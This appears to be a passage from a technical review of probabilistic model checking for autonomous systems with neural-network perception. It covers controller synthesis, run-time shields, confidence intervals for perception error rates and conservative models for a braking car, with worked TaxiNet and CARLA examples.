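The assumption seems doubtful for a camera, because low sun or a wet surface that causes one rejection will probably still be there for the next image. Suppose the guard rejects 90% of images in glare and 10% of the others, and glare is present about 10% of the time. The overall rejection rate is still 17.9%. But if the glare lasts for all ten readings, the probability of ten rejections in a row is about 3.4%, a million times higher than in the model.

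Even if aborting is safe, this error can affect the failure probability as well as how often the aircraft stops. In the same example, glare images make up about 1.2% of the test images that pass the guard. In operation, an aircraft in glare keeps taking images until one passes, which happens within ten attempts about 65% of the time. Glare images would then make up about 6.7% of the images that reach the controller. If the network is less accurate on glare images, even those that pass the guard, the re-estimated table understates how often the network errs in operation.

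Waiting longer between images would make them less alike, but the aircraft would move in the meantime. The model assumes that it stays in place however many new images the system takes. Engineers could test whether rejections are independent by recording bursts of consecutive images and counting how often one rejection follows another. They could not get this count from the shuffled single images used for a confusion matrix.

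### Using the table to choose a controller

The analysis so far assumes a fixed controller, but a model checker can also compare many possible controllers. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a clear shift towards this use in recent years. DeepDECS, by Calinescu and colleagues, compares possible controllers for systems with neural perception.

Engineers start with a model of the system that assumes perfect perception and leaves the controller's decisions open. DeepDECS adds the network's errors to this model and then searches for good decisions. The requirements include constraints, which every acceptable controller must meet, and objectives, which are quantities to maximize or minimize. When objectives conflict, the result is a set of Pareto-optimal controllers, meaning that no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

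In the mobile robot example, the robot stops at a waypoint and must decide whether to wait or go on, with safety and travel time as conflicting objectives. The journey must be free of collisions with a probability of at least 0.9. The robot encounters another moving agent with probability 0.8, and the two are then on a collision course with probability 0.25. A robot that never waited would therefore collide 20% of the time, twice as often as the constraint allows.

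Unlike the TaxiNet guard, the robot's confidence check does not reject anything. The perception table has four columns, one for each combination of prediction and check result. The published counts give these probabilities:

| True situation | "Collision", passed | "Collision", failed | "Clear", passed | "Clear", failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a collision course | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
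| Not on a collision course | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.20 |

The controller has one adjustable number for each column, the probability of waiting. Calinescu and colleagues varied each probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 14,641 controllers. They evaluated each controller with PRISM, discarded those that broke the constraint and kept the Pareto-optimal ones.

Four simple controllers illustrate the trade-off. The figures below are hand-calculated from the published probabilities and times, assuming that a collision can happen only if the other agent is present. A wait takes 5 time units, the journey itself takes 9.95, and a collision adds 2.57.

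| When the robot waits | Probability of collision | Expected journey time |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.20 | 10.5 |
| After "collision" if the check passed | 0.13 | 10.8 |
| After any "collision" | 0.03 | 12.3 |
| Unless the output is "clear" and the check passed | 0.01 | 14.0 |

Only the last two meet the constraint, and the choice between them depends on how much a collision matters compared with a delay. Controllers that wait only some of the time give intermediate results.

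Calinescu and colleagues compared DeepDECS with a baseline that treats every prediction as correct. The baseline's controllers did not perform as its model predicted. In a second application, which issues alerts to keep the driver of a partly automated car attentive, DeepDECS found controllers that met the limits on risk and nuisance, but the baseline did not. A run-time check improved the trade-offs in both applications, and adding a second check brought much smaller gains.

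They also prove that an extra check can never make the best available controller worse, because the controller can ignore a useless check and do the opposite of what a reliably wrong one indicates. The proof assumes an accurate table, so it does not cover a check whose error rates were estimated badly. Another of their theorems gives engineers a quick preliminary test, because if no controller meets the requirements with perfect perception, none will meet them with a neural network.

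If the controller's decisions were the open choices of an MDP, a standard solver would pick the best action for each state of the model, and that state includes the true situation, which the robot cannot see. The resulting controller would wait exactly when a collision was coming. DeepDECS avoids this by giving the controller the same waiting probability in all states that have the same prediction and check result. Partially observable MDPs, which are built for hidden states, would be an alternative, but Calinescu and colleagues found that the available tools could not handle their combinations of constraints and objectives.

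The search takes the most computing time. For the robot, it took under an hour on a laptop. The driver-alert system had too many possible controllers to try them all, so a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates, searched for five hours on five processors. The number of possible controllers grows exponentially with the number of checks.

A less ambitious option is a shield, which only blocks some of an existing controller's actions. In the robot study by Scarbro and colleagues, the network outputs a set of possible states that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows only actions that are acceptable in every state of the set, so the robot gets stuck if there are none.

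They had no proof that the shielded robot would be safe overall with imperfect perception, so they measured its safety with a perception table and PRISM. The table had a column for each set of states the network might output. Raising the chosen probability from 95% to 99.5% made the robot less likely to fail but much more likely to get stuck, because the sets grew larger. At 95%, the robot completed its run more often than one whose shield used a single estimate.

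## Bounding error rates estimated from limited data

Each entry in a perception table is a probability estimated from a finite set of images. To make a claim about the real system, engineers need to bound how far each estimate may be from the true probability and use the model to calculate how much those errors could change the result.

### Why a point estimate gives no guarantee

When the aircraft pointed left, TaxiNet output "straight" for 91 of 2,101 images. Păsăreanu and colleagues entered this share, 0.043, in their model as a point estimate, or single best guess, of the error probability. If the true probability were 0.05, a set of 2,101 images would contain 105 of these errors on average, but about one set in twelve would contain 91 or fewer. The data therefore do not rule out 0.05, and the point estimate alone does not show which higher values they do rule out.

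A point estimate of an error rate is too low about half the time, so a model built from point estimates may make the system look safer than it is. The uncertainty is largest relative to the error rate when errors are rare. If a network makes 10 errors on 1,000 images, the estimate is 1%, but a true rate of 1.8% is still plausible.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, measured the effect on an automatic braking system in the CARLA driving simulator. The car brakes when an object detector, YOLO11, detects an obstacle ahead. It crashed in 330 of 500 test runs. They modelled the detector with bins of various widths, and the safety probabilities computed from point estimates never matched the observed one. When they used confidence intervals instead, the computed range included the observed value as long as the bins were narrow.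 (With wider bins, they also had to widen the intervals to allow for variation inside a bin.)

### The Clopper-Pearson interval

A confidence interval gives a range instead of a single number. Cleaveland and colleagues, Peper and colleagues, and Scarbro and Mangal all use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which contains every probability under which the observed count would not be unusually high or low.

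Let *n* be the number of images taken in one true state and *k* the number for which the network gave a particular estimate. Let δ be the chance of a wrong interval that the engineer accepts, such as 5%. If the true probability is *p* and the images are independent, the number of such outputs, *X*, follows the binomial distribution:

Pr [ *X* = *i* ] = (*n* choose *i*) · *p*ⁱ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

As *p* rises, a count of *k* or fewer becomes less likely. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which the probability of such a low count has fallen to δ/2. The lower limit is the value at which a count of *k* or more has probability δ/2. Both have a closed form:

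lower limit = BetaInv(δ/2; *k*, *n* − *k* + 1)

upper limit = BetaInv(1 − δ/2; *k* + 1, *n* − *k*)

BetaInv(*q*; *a*, *b*) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* has probability *q*, and any statistics package computes it. For 91 errors in 2,101 images, the 95% interval runs from about 0.035 to 0.053.

The upper limit is below the true probability *p* only when the count is so small that, under *p*, the chance of a count that small or smaller is below δ/2. This happens in at most a fraction δ/2 of data sets. The same argument applies to the lower limit, so the interval excludes *p* in at most a fraction δ of data sets, for every *n* and *p*. Scarbro and Mangal considered the Wilson interval, a common alternative, but it can exclude *p* more often than stated, especially when *p* is near 0 or 1. Many perception probabilities are near 0 or 1, so they accepted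 the wider Clopper-Pearson intervals.

More images narrow the interval slowly. Halving its width takes about four times as many.

### Errors that never appear in the data

TaxiNet did not output "right" for any of the 2,101 images in which the aircraft pointed left. If this error has probability *q*, the chance of not seeing it in *n* independent images is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence bound on *q* of 1 − 0.05^(1/2101), or about 0.0014, so the error could still occur as often as once in 700 images. When an error never appears in *n* images, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, which is about 0.0075 for the 398 images of an aircraft on the far left.

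This one-sided limit puts the whole 5% on the upper side because the lower limit for a zero count is already zero. Scarbro and Mangal use the two-sided formula even for zero counts, which gives 0.0018 instead.

A zero in the table can remove a path to failure from the model. Suppose the aircraft is on the far left and points left. Steering further left would take it past the 35-degree limit. Under the published rules, the controller steers further left only if the network outputs a right heading or a position right of the line, and the data contain no example of either in this situation. The model therefore gives this turn a probability of zero. If the one-sided limits replace the zeros, the probability could be nearly one in a thousand each time the aircraft is in that state.

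When Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the failure probability, they left out all transitions they had not observed. They acknowledge that each one should strictly have its own unknown probability, but including them slowed the calculation. In one comparison, it took 140.7 seconds with the unobserved transitions and 5.8 seconds without them, and the intervals differed very little. However, that comparison covered only two moves of the aircraft. The aircraft needs two moves to reach the far left, so the deleted turn described above could not have affected the result. The omission may matter more over a longer run.

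### Frames from the same drive

The binomial formula assumes that images are drawn independently, but frames from one video clip share the same light, weather and surface, so their errors tend to occur together.

Survey statisticians deal with grouped data by calculating an effective sample size. If each clip has *m* frames, and errors on two frames of the same clip have correlation ρ, then *n* frames carry about as much information as

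*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent frames. Suppose the 2,101 left-pointing images came from clips of 100 frames each, with a correlation of 0.2. The denominator is 20.8, so the images are worth about 101 independent ones. The 95% interval around the estimate of 0.043 then grows to roughly 0.013 to 0.10. The one-sided limit for an error that never appeared rises from 0.14% to 2.9%.

Making clips longer adds little information about the error rate. If errors on frames from the same clip have a correlation of 0.2, the clip provides no more information than five independent images, however many frames it has. Engineers need more clips, ideally from different days and places. They can estimate the correlation by comparing error rates across clips, but not for an error that never occurred in the data.

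In the CARLA experiment, Cleaveland and colleagues collected 181,000 frames from 500 runs and used the frame counts directly in their binomial intervals, which treats the frames as independent. Each run started about 210 metres from the obstacle, so a bin 5 metres wide would hold around 4,300 frames, or nine per run. If the nine frames from each run were fully alike, the bin would hold only 500 independent observations, and its interval should be about three times as wide. The correct width is probably somewhere in between. Splitting the data by distance limits the problem, because no single run supplies most of a bin's frames.

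### Covering the whole table at once

A claim about the whole system depends on all the intervals being correct at once, but a 95% interval may miss the true probability in 5% of data sets. The TaxiNet tables have 34 entries. If each interval missed exactly 5% of the time, independently of the others, all 34 would be correct for only 17% of data sets.

The standard tool is the union bound. The probability that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of the probabilities that each one misses, even if the misses depend on each other. Engineers who accept a total error of α_MC can therefore divide it among the entries of the table. For TaxiNet, a total error of 5% split equally among 34 entries gives each one 0.05/34, or about 0.15%.

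| True state and output | Count | 95% interval for this entry alone | Interval when all 34 hold with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading left, output "straight" | 91 of 2,101 | 0.035 to 0.053 | 0.030 to 0.059 |
| Heading left, output "right" | 0 of 2,101 | 0 to 0.0018 | 0 to 0.0034 |
| Far left, output "near right" | 0 of 398 | 0 to 0.009 | 0 to 0.018 |

The first interval becomes about 60% wider, although its permitted error is 34 times smaller. Intervals widen more for a joint table of position and heading, which has 225 entries and an average of 740 images per row. In an average row, an output that never appeared could then have a probability of up to 1.2%.

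Scarbro and Mangal divide the error over every state-output pair in this way. They note that the union bound is looser than necessary because the entries of a row come from the same images, so one entry can rise only if another falls. A method that uses this dependence could give narrower intervals.

Cleaveland and colleagues need fewer intervals because their detector has only two outputs, detection and no detection. The two probabilities sum to one, so one interval per bin bounds both. They divide α_MC by the number of bins to get the error probability allowed for each interval. By the union bound, all the intervals then hold at once with probability at least 1 − α_MC. With 40 bins and a total error of 5%, for example, each interval has a confidence of 99.875%.

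Peper and colleagues instead divide the error by the number of possible estimates, but not by the number of states (Algorithm 1). This gives 95% confidence in the row for any one state, but not in all rows at once. Their first case study has 576 states, so the union bound on the probability that at least one row is wrong is 576 × 0.05 = 28.8, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. In practice, fewer than 5% of rows will be wrong, since both the Clopper-Pearson interval and the division within each row are cautious. But the algorithm does not establish the 95% confidence in the whole model that Peper and colleagues claim.

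Their safety theorem is still logically valid, because it assumes that the whole table is correct. They also checked that their models covered every real trajectory they recorded. This tests which transitions are possible, but gives little information about whether each probability lies in its interval.

This is easily fixed by dividing by the number of pairs of states and estimates. The second case study, the mountain car, has 1,008 states and 11 possible estimates, so the division should be by 11,088 instead of 11. With the 100 images collected per state, the upper limit for an estimate that never occurred would then rise from 5.9% to 12%. Algorithm 1 also needs to be changed to compute intervals for such estimates, since it goes through only those that appear in the data.

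### From intervals to a failure probability

Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to turn the uncertainty in the table into a confidence interval for the failure probability. FACT first replaces each estimated probability with a symbol and derives an algebraic expression for the failure probability. It then computes confidence intervals for the symbols from the counts and searches for the smallest and largest values of the expression within those intervals.

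The three-state vehicle model is small enough to calculate the bounds by hand. Its probability of leaving the road within three moves is *ab*(2 − *a*), where *a* is the error probability at the centre of the lane and *b* is the error probability at the edge. Suppose 1,000 images from each state contain 100 errors at the centre and 200 at the edge. Allowing a 5% chance in total that an interval misses its true value, split between the two, the intervals are 0.080 to 0.123 for *a* and 0.172 to 0.230 for *b*. The expression increases with both *a* and *b*, so the two lower limits give its minimum and the two upper limits give its maximum. The resulting range is 0.026 to 0.053, around a point estimate of 0.038.

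The expressions for TaxiNet soon became unmanageable, so in 2023 Păsăreanu and colleagues had to stop at N = 4, or three moves, under a two-hour limit. The intervals were narrower for the system with the run-time guard. The intervals for the probability of aborting, which was around one in a million, did not widen steadily with the confidence level as they should have. The researchers suspect the optimisation software could not handle such small numbers.

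An interval MDP avoids the algebra. The model checker works backwards from the failure state, one step at a time, and in each row it picks the worst distribution that the intervals allow. For example, when the aircraft is slightly right of the line and points right, the output "left" is the most dangerous because it can make the controller steer further right. "Straight" is the next worst, and "right" is the best. The intervals below are among 34 that hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

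| Heading output | Point estimate | Interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.107 | 0.086 to 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Straight | 0.377 | 0.343 to 0.413 | 0.389 |
| Right | 0.516 | 0.480 to 0.552 | 0.480 |

The checker first sets each output's probability to its lower limit. These limits add up to 0.909, which leaves 0.091 to distribute. The checker adds 0.045 to "left", which brings it to its upper limit, and the remaining 0.046 to "straight". "Right" stays at its lower limit. The checker cannot use all three upper limits because they add up to more than 1. With the position probabilities held at their estimates, the chance that the controller steers right and exceeds the heading limit rises from 0.037 to 0.045.

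Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, show that a row can have exponentially many extreme distributions. Filling the outputs from worst to best finds the right one without listing them all, which keeps the calculation fast. Peper and colleagues report that PRISM took about 15 seconds to check a property with a 100-step limit on a model with about 16,000 transitions, at the resolution of their first case study.

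The faster interval method is also more conservative. FACT looks for a single value of each probability and uses it throughout the run, whereas an interval MDP allows a new choice at every visit to a state. The TaxiNet row for a left heading also applies to all five positions, and the checker may choose different values for each. Any error this introduces is on the safe side, but the bound can be loose. In the first case study by Peper and colleagues, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint despite noisy estimates of its location. It succeeded in every run of four test sets, while the interval MDP guaranteed a success probability of only 0.58. The bins and the intervals both contribute to this gap, but the published results do not separate their effects.

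Zero counts cause a further difficulty because an interval that starts at zero lets the worst-case choice remove the transition altogether. Bahmani and colleagues call an interval model unstable if any possible transition has such an interval, and stable otherwise. In the three-state example, the vehicle never leaves the road if the error probability at the edge is exactly zero, but is certain to leave eventually if that probability is any higher. Methods that analyze runs of unlimited length must account for this jump, and Bahmani and colleagues show that unstable models need stronger techniques for complex requirements.

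Cleaveland and colleagues allow only positive lower limits for possible transitions, because the checking algorithms they use require it. For a query with a time limit, engineers can replace a lower limit of zero with a tiny positive number. This changes the result only slightly, because the probability of failure over a fixed number of steps varies smoothly with the table's entries. Engineers must not replace the whole interval with zero.

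### Bayesian estimates

Bayesian statistics offers another way to express the uncertainty. It starts from a prior, a distribution over the possible values of a row before anyone has looked at the data, and updates it with the counts. The usual prior for a row of probabilities is the Dirichlet distribution. It has one parameter for each possible estimate, and the update simply adds each count to its parameter. Peper and colleagues start every parameter at 1, which treats all possible rows as equally likely. (They use the result to test whether a model still fits a new environment.)

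For a left heading, the TaxiNet counts of 91, 2,010 and 0 become parameters of 92, 2,011 and 1. The average probability of the output "right" is then 1/2,104, or about 0.0005, so the table no longer contains a zero. The 95% upper limit for this entry is 0.0014, and the central 95% range for the output "straight" is 0.035 to 0.053. Both match the Clopper-Pearson figures to the precision given.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true probability for at least 95% of data sets, but we can't infer from this how likely one particular interval is to contain the true value. The Bayesian range contains the true value with 95% probability, given the prior and the images. An engineer would more naturally want to know this probability, but someone who rejects the prior has no reason to accept it.

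The prior hardly matters when there are thousands of images, but it can dominate when there are few. In Peper and colleagues' mountain car example, 28 observations fall on four of the 11 possible estimates. The prior adds one to the count for each of the 11, so the seven estimates that never occurred have a combined probability of 7/39, or 18%, on average. This is cautious if the controller responds to the unseen estimates with dangerous actions, because the prior then overstates the risk, but if it responds with safe actions, the prior understates it.

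The Bayesian approach also avoids combining the worst case for every error rate. An engineer can draw many complete tables from the updated distribution, compute the failure probability for each and see how much the results vary. For the three-state model with 1,000 images per state, a hand calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.031 to 0.048, compared with 0.026 to 0.053 from the confidence intervals. The range is narrower because the two error rates are unlikely to both be at their unfavourable ends at the same time.

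### Intervals in a running system

The intervals can also help a system choose safe actions while it operates, as in the shield that Scarbro and Mangal introduced in April 2026.

The model is an interval POMDP, a partially observable Markov decision process whose perception probabilities are intervals. In an ordinary POMDP, the system keeps a belief, a probability for each possible true state. After each action, it updates the belief to account for where it may have moved. It then multiplies each state's probability by the chance that the network would give the latest output in that state, and rescales the results to sum to one. When the perception probabilities are intervals, this update yields a set of beliefs rather than one.

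Scarbro and Mangal give an example with two states and an action that leaves the state unchanged. The belief in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives an output that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible new belief in state 1 is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54,

and the highest, from the opposite ends of the intervals, is 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, its worst-case probability of being safe is 0.54. A shield with a threshold of 0.5 would allow it and one with a threshold of 0.6 would block it.

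With more states and steps, the exact set of beliefs becomes too complicated to track. The shield therefore stores only a lower and an upper limit for each state's probability, and recomputes them after every output by linear programming. The set of beliefs within these limits, called an envelope, always contains the exact set but may contain other beliefs too, so the shield can block some actions unnecessarily.

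The shield takes its list of safe actions for each state from an existing shield that assumes perfect perception. Each listed action keeps the system in a safe set of states with probability at least γ. The new shield allows an action only if, under every belief in the envelope, the action is on the list for the true state with probability at least β. The chance of staying safe is then at least βγ per step and (βγ)ᴴ over *H* steps. This guarantee holds with confidence λ, the probability that all intervals are correct.

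The bound shrinks quickly. In all four benchmarks γ is 1, so a threshold of 0.95 guarantees a safety probability of only 0.36 over the 20 steps of a TaxiNet run. In simulation, 66% of the runs with this threshold avoided failure. At a threshold of 0.85, the guarantee falls to 0.04, and 56.5% of the simulated runs avoided failure.

The experiments compared the envelope with a shield that uses point estimates and with one that tracks a random sample of the possible beliefs. A run counts as stuck if the shield blocks every action. The table shows each shield's results at the threshold with the fewest failures, based on 200 runs in which the true perception probabilities were random values from the intervals. Obstacle is a grid on which a robot must avoid certain cells.

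| Benchmark | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Point estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| TaxiNet | Sampled beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% |
| TaxiNet | Envelope | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacle | Point estimates | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Obstacle | Sampled beliefs | 8% | 86% | 6% |
| Obstacle | Envelope | 6% | 80% | 14% |

The envelope had the fewest failures of the three on both benchmarks. On Obstacle, it did this mostly by stopping the robot, and fewer than half as many runs finished safely as with point estimates. When Scarbro and Mangal searched the intervals for the perception probabilities that caused the most failures, the envelope failed in 27% of TaxiNet runs and the point-estimate shield in 37.5%. Each TaxiNet failure rate has a standard error of about three percentage points. The envelope also failed more often at a threshold of 0.95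 than at 0.90 in the first TaxiNet test, which suggests small differences between the shields mean little.

On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the network's outputs almost identify the true state. All the shields that could run on it completed 97% to 99% of runs safely at their best thresholds, so intervals brought no benefit. The envelope was too slow for CartPole, which has 82 states, and for Refuel, which has 344.

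Scarbro and Mangal also compared the envelope with the earlier type of shield in which the network outputs a set of possible states. At its safest setting on simulated TaxiNet data, that shield failed in 12.5% of runs but got stuck in 85.5%. On the same data, the envelope failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%.

The confidence λ for these experiments is unclear because the paper gives an error level of 5% for the intervals without stating whether this is the total or the level for each entry. The TaxiNet model has 256 entries (16 states by 16 outputs), and if each has an error level of 5%, the union bound gives no overall guarantee. A stricter level may have only a modest practical effect, since varying it between 1% and 30% on TaxiNet changed the shield's behaviour much less than varying the threshold β did.

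## Error rates that vary within one discrete state

A confidence interval computed from the images in a bin bounds the network's average error rate over that bin. But the vehicle is always at a particular point in the bin, where the error rate may lie outside the interval. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore widened the intervals in their model of the car that brakes for an obstacle.

### Why the average is not enough

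For one of their two experiments, they replaced the neural network with a synthetic detector, so that they would know its true performance. If the obstacle is *x* metres away, the detector finds it with probability

*p*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(*x* − 35))).

This gives a detection probability of 0.622 at 30 m, 0.5 at 35 m and 0.378 at 40 m. An engineer who treats 30 to 40 m as one bin and spreads the test images evenly over it will measure a detection rate of about 0.5. With 10,000 independent images, the 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.51. The true probability lies in that range only between 34.6 and 35.4 m, which is less than a tenth of the bin. More images would narrow the interval, so it would contain the true probability over even less of the bin.

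The error can make the car look safer than it is. Suppose the car takes one image in the middle of each metre and can stop in time only if it detects the obstacle at least once between 40 and 35 m. If misses are independent, the true probability of missing the obstacle in all five images is 5.5%. A model that uses the bin's average detection rate gives 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. The model's figure is too low because the five images come from the far half of the bin, where the detector performs worse than its average for the bin.

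The average depends on where in the bin the images come from. If most of them show the obstacle at 30 to 32 m, the measured rate will be close to 0.6, although the detector is the same. A bin therefore has a single true detection rate only if the rate is constant across it.

Cleaveland and colleagues point out that Păsăreanu and colleagues put confidence intervals around the error rates in their TaxiNet study but did not allow for variation within a discrete state. Peper and colleagues do not allow for it either, although the noise in their waypoint experiment changes with the agent's distance from the waypoint and so varies within each bin.

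### Widening the intervals

The method needs a set of images labelled with the true state and the detector's output. It has three steps:

1. Divide the continuous states into bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of images.
2. Compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection probability in each bin, from *l* to *u*, with the permitted error shared among the bins.
3. Fit one logistic regression to the whole data set, measure how much the fitted curve changes across each bin, and widen the bin's interval by that amount at both ends.

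A logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve that gives the detection probability at every state. If LR(*x*) is the fitted curve, the widening for bin *s* is

δ(*s*) = max LR(*x*) − min LR(*x*), over all *x* in *s*,

and the final interval runs from *l* − δ(*s*) to *u* + δ(*s*).

For the synthetic detector, a good fit gives δ = 0.622 − 0.378, or about 0.245, for the bin from 30 to 40 m. Even with unlimited images, the interval around the average of 0.5 runs from 0.255 to 0.745. For a bin from 30 to 32 m, the interval needs to widen by only about 0.048 at each end.

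The method adds the full spread at both ends because the average could be anywhere between the lowest and highest rates in the bin. If nearly all the images came from 30 m, the average would be close to 0.622, and the rate at 40 m would be almost 0.245 below it. With evenly spread images, half the widening would be enough in this example, so the final interval is about twice as wide as the range it has to cover.

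In the five-image example, the worst case for the 10 m bin is a detection probability of 0.255 in every image. The upper bound on the probability of missing all five is then 0.745⁵, or 23%. This bound is safe, but it is about four times the true probability of 5.5%. With 2 m bins, the bound falls to 8.3%. Neither bound includes sampling error.

### The theorem and its main assumption

Cleaveland and colleagues call a model of the whole system conservative if the lowest safety probability it allows is no higher than the real system's. They prove that their method produces a conservative model, and that the highest safety probability this model allows is no lower than the real system's.

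In the proof, each bin's confidence interval contains the bin's average detection rate, except with a small probability. The highest rate in the bin exceeds the average by at most the true spread, so it is at most *u* + δ(*s*) if δ(*s*) is at least the true spread. The same argument applies to the lowest rate. By the union bound, all the intervals are correct with probability at least 1 − α_MC, where α_MC is the total permitted error. Combined with a model of the controller and motion that includes everything the car can do, these intervals cover the real system's behaviour.

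The printed theorem leaves out the probability 1 − α_MC, but the proof depends on it. In the abstract of the conference version, *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Model Checking*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) state that the models are conservative "with a user-specified probability".

The main assumption is that the fitted spread is at least as large as the true spread in every bin. In a footnote, Cleaveland and colleagues take this to mean that some choice of parameters for the logistic curve matches the true detection probabilities. That condition does not quite guarantee the assumption, because a curve fitted to a finite sample can still be slightly too flat. If the fit to the synthetic detector gave a coefficient of 0.095 instead of 0.1, the spread from 30 to 40 m would be 0.233 instead of 0.245. The interval would usually be wide enough to cover an error of this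 size.

A larger problem arises if the true curve has a different shape from the fitted one. Suppose a detector finds the obstacle 90% of the time between 20 and 25 m, except for one metre where the rate drops to 30%. The average over the bin is 78%. With distance as its only input, a logistic curve can only rise or only fall, so it misses the dip and might change by just 0.03 across the bin. The widened interval is then roughly 0.75 to 0.81, which contains neither 0.9 nor 0.3. The theorem no longer applies, and the computed lower bound on safety may be higher than the true value. The model checker's output would not show this error, and more images from the same bin would only narrow the sampling interval.

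An engineer can look for such dips by measuring detection rates in much narrower bins and comparing them with the curve, but this can't rule out dips narrower than those bins. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If the state is continuous and nothing is known about how the probability varies with it, valid confidence intervals for the probability at a state cannot shrink towards zero width, however large the sample. For an outcome with probability 0.5 at every state, Barber's formula gives 95% intervals an average width of at least 0.95.

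A sample from a continuous range practically never includes the same state twice. The data therefore cannot distinguish a detector that works half the time at every distance from one that always works at some distances and always fails at others, if the two kinds of distance are finely mixed. But when states are truly discrete, intervals can shrink without further assumptions, in some cases even when there are more possible states than data points, according to *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021).

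Instead of assuming a logistic curve, an engineer could widen each interval by a limit on how fast the detection rate changes with distance, such as 0.025 per metre for the synthetic detector, multiplied by the bin width. This requires justifying the limit, which would be hard for a neural network. In either case, the widening accounts only for variation with the variables in the model, here distance, and any variation with lighting or weather is still averaged over.

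### Choosing the bin size

Narrow bins need less widening, but each contains fewer images, so its confidence interval is wider. The total permitted error also has to cover more bins. The following calculation for the synthetic detector assumes 10,000 independent images spread evenly over 100 m and an overall confidence of 95%. All the bins are centred on 35 m, where the detection rate changes fastest.

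| Bin width | Images in bin | Sampling error each way | Widening each way | Final interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 100 | 0.174 | 0.025 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 2 m | 200 | 0.117 | 0.050 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 5 m | 500 | 0.068 | 0.124 | 0.31 to 0.69 |
| 10 m | 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.245 | 0.21 to 0.79 |
| 20 m | 2,000 | 0.029 | 0.462 | 0.01 to 0.99 |

A width of about 2 m is best here. At 20 m the interval excludes almost nothing, although that bin has the most images.

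With eight times as many images, the best bins would be half as wide, and the final interval would also be about half as wide. Halving the interval would take only four times as many images for a truly discrete state, but sixteen times as many if the detection rate depended on two continuous variables, such as distance and viewing angle. These figures agree with the best possible convergence rates that Barber cites for probabilities that change at no more than a known rate.

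The best bin width also varies with distance. Between 80 and 90 m, the synthetic detector almost never finds the obstacle, and its detection probability changes by only 0.007, so a 10 m bin would do no harm there. Cleaveland and colleagues tried other ways of placing the bin boundaries and report that these had little or no effect on the results.

Bin size also affects the model of the vehicle's motion. In a small test, Peper and colleagues varied the size of the square tiles in their waypoint experiment. The guaranteed probability of success was 0.036 with tiles 1.0 unit wide, 0.067 at 0.8, 0.695 at 0.75 and 0.9998 at 0.5. Checking took 7.8 seconds with the largest tiles and 15.4 seconds with the smallest.

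Perception probably accounts for only part of this improvement. The agent moves at most 0.7 units per step, so it can take a step without leaving a tile 1.0 unit wide. The model does not record where in the tile the agent is, so in the model's worst case the agent can stay there until time runs out. The exact figures deserve some caution. For the same property, the main results for 0.5-unit tiles give guarantees between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on the starting position, and the paper does not explain the difference.

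Cleaveland and colleagues let the perception bins differ from the motion bins. Where the two sets overlap, the model leaves open which perception bin applies, and verification covers each possibility. An engineer can therefore track the car's position finely without estimating a separate detection rate for every small step.

### The braking experiments

In both experiments, the car starts 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and must stay more than 5 m away from it. The controller measures danger by the time to collision (distance divided by speed) and by a warning index, which compares the distance left over after braking with the distance the car covers during a driver's two-second reaction time. If the detector finds the obstacle, the car brakes fully when both measures are below their thresholds, lightly when only one is, and not at all otherwise. If the detector misses the obstacle, the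 car does not brake at that step.

The synthetic detector let Cleaveland and colleagues compare their method with a model built from the true detection probabilities. In the CARLA experiment, YOLO11 had to detect a red Toyota Prius. The 181,000 frames of perception data came from runs towards the Prius at a constant 6 m/s.

Of 500 separate braking runs, 330 ended in a crash, which gives a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.70 for the probability of a crash. The true safety probability is therefore probably between 0.30 and 0.38.

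The table compares four ways of building the perception model at several bin widths and shows when the computed range contained the safety probability observed in the runs.

| Perception model | Synthetic detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate for each bin | Similar to unwidened intervals, but with narrower ranges | Never |
| Confidence interval for each bin, not widened | Only with very small bins | Only with small bins |
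| Fitted logistic curve with its own confidence interval | Almost the same result as the true probabilities | Not with small bins |
| Confidence interval for each bin, widened | At every bin width | At every bin width |

Even the point estimates lead to a range of safety probabilities, because the model of the car's motion contains open choices.

The results for the fitted curve show why the method uses it only to measure the spread. The curve reproduces the synthetic detector almost perfectly because that detector follows a logistic formula exactly, but YOLO11 does not follow one. With wide bins, the curve changes enough across each bin to cover the mismatch, but with small bins its range is too narrow. The curve's confidence interval does not account for this mismatch, because it reflects uncertainty about which logistic curve fits best, on the assumption that one of them is right.

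This poor fit also gives some reason to doubt that the theorem's main assumption holds in the CARLA experiment. A curve at the wrong height can still have a large enough spread, so the assumption may hold anyway. Cleaveland and colleagues write that it was "largely upheld" in their case studies and leave a theoretical investigation to future work. For YOLO11 they did not know the true probabilities, so they could compare the spreads only with estimates.

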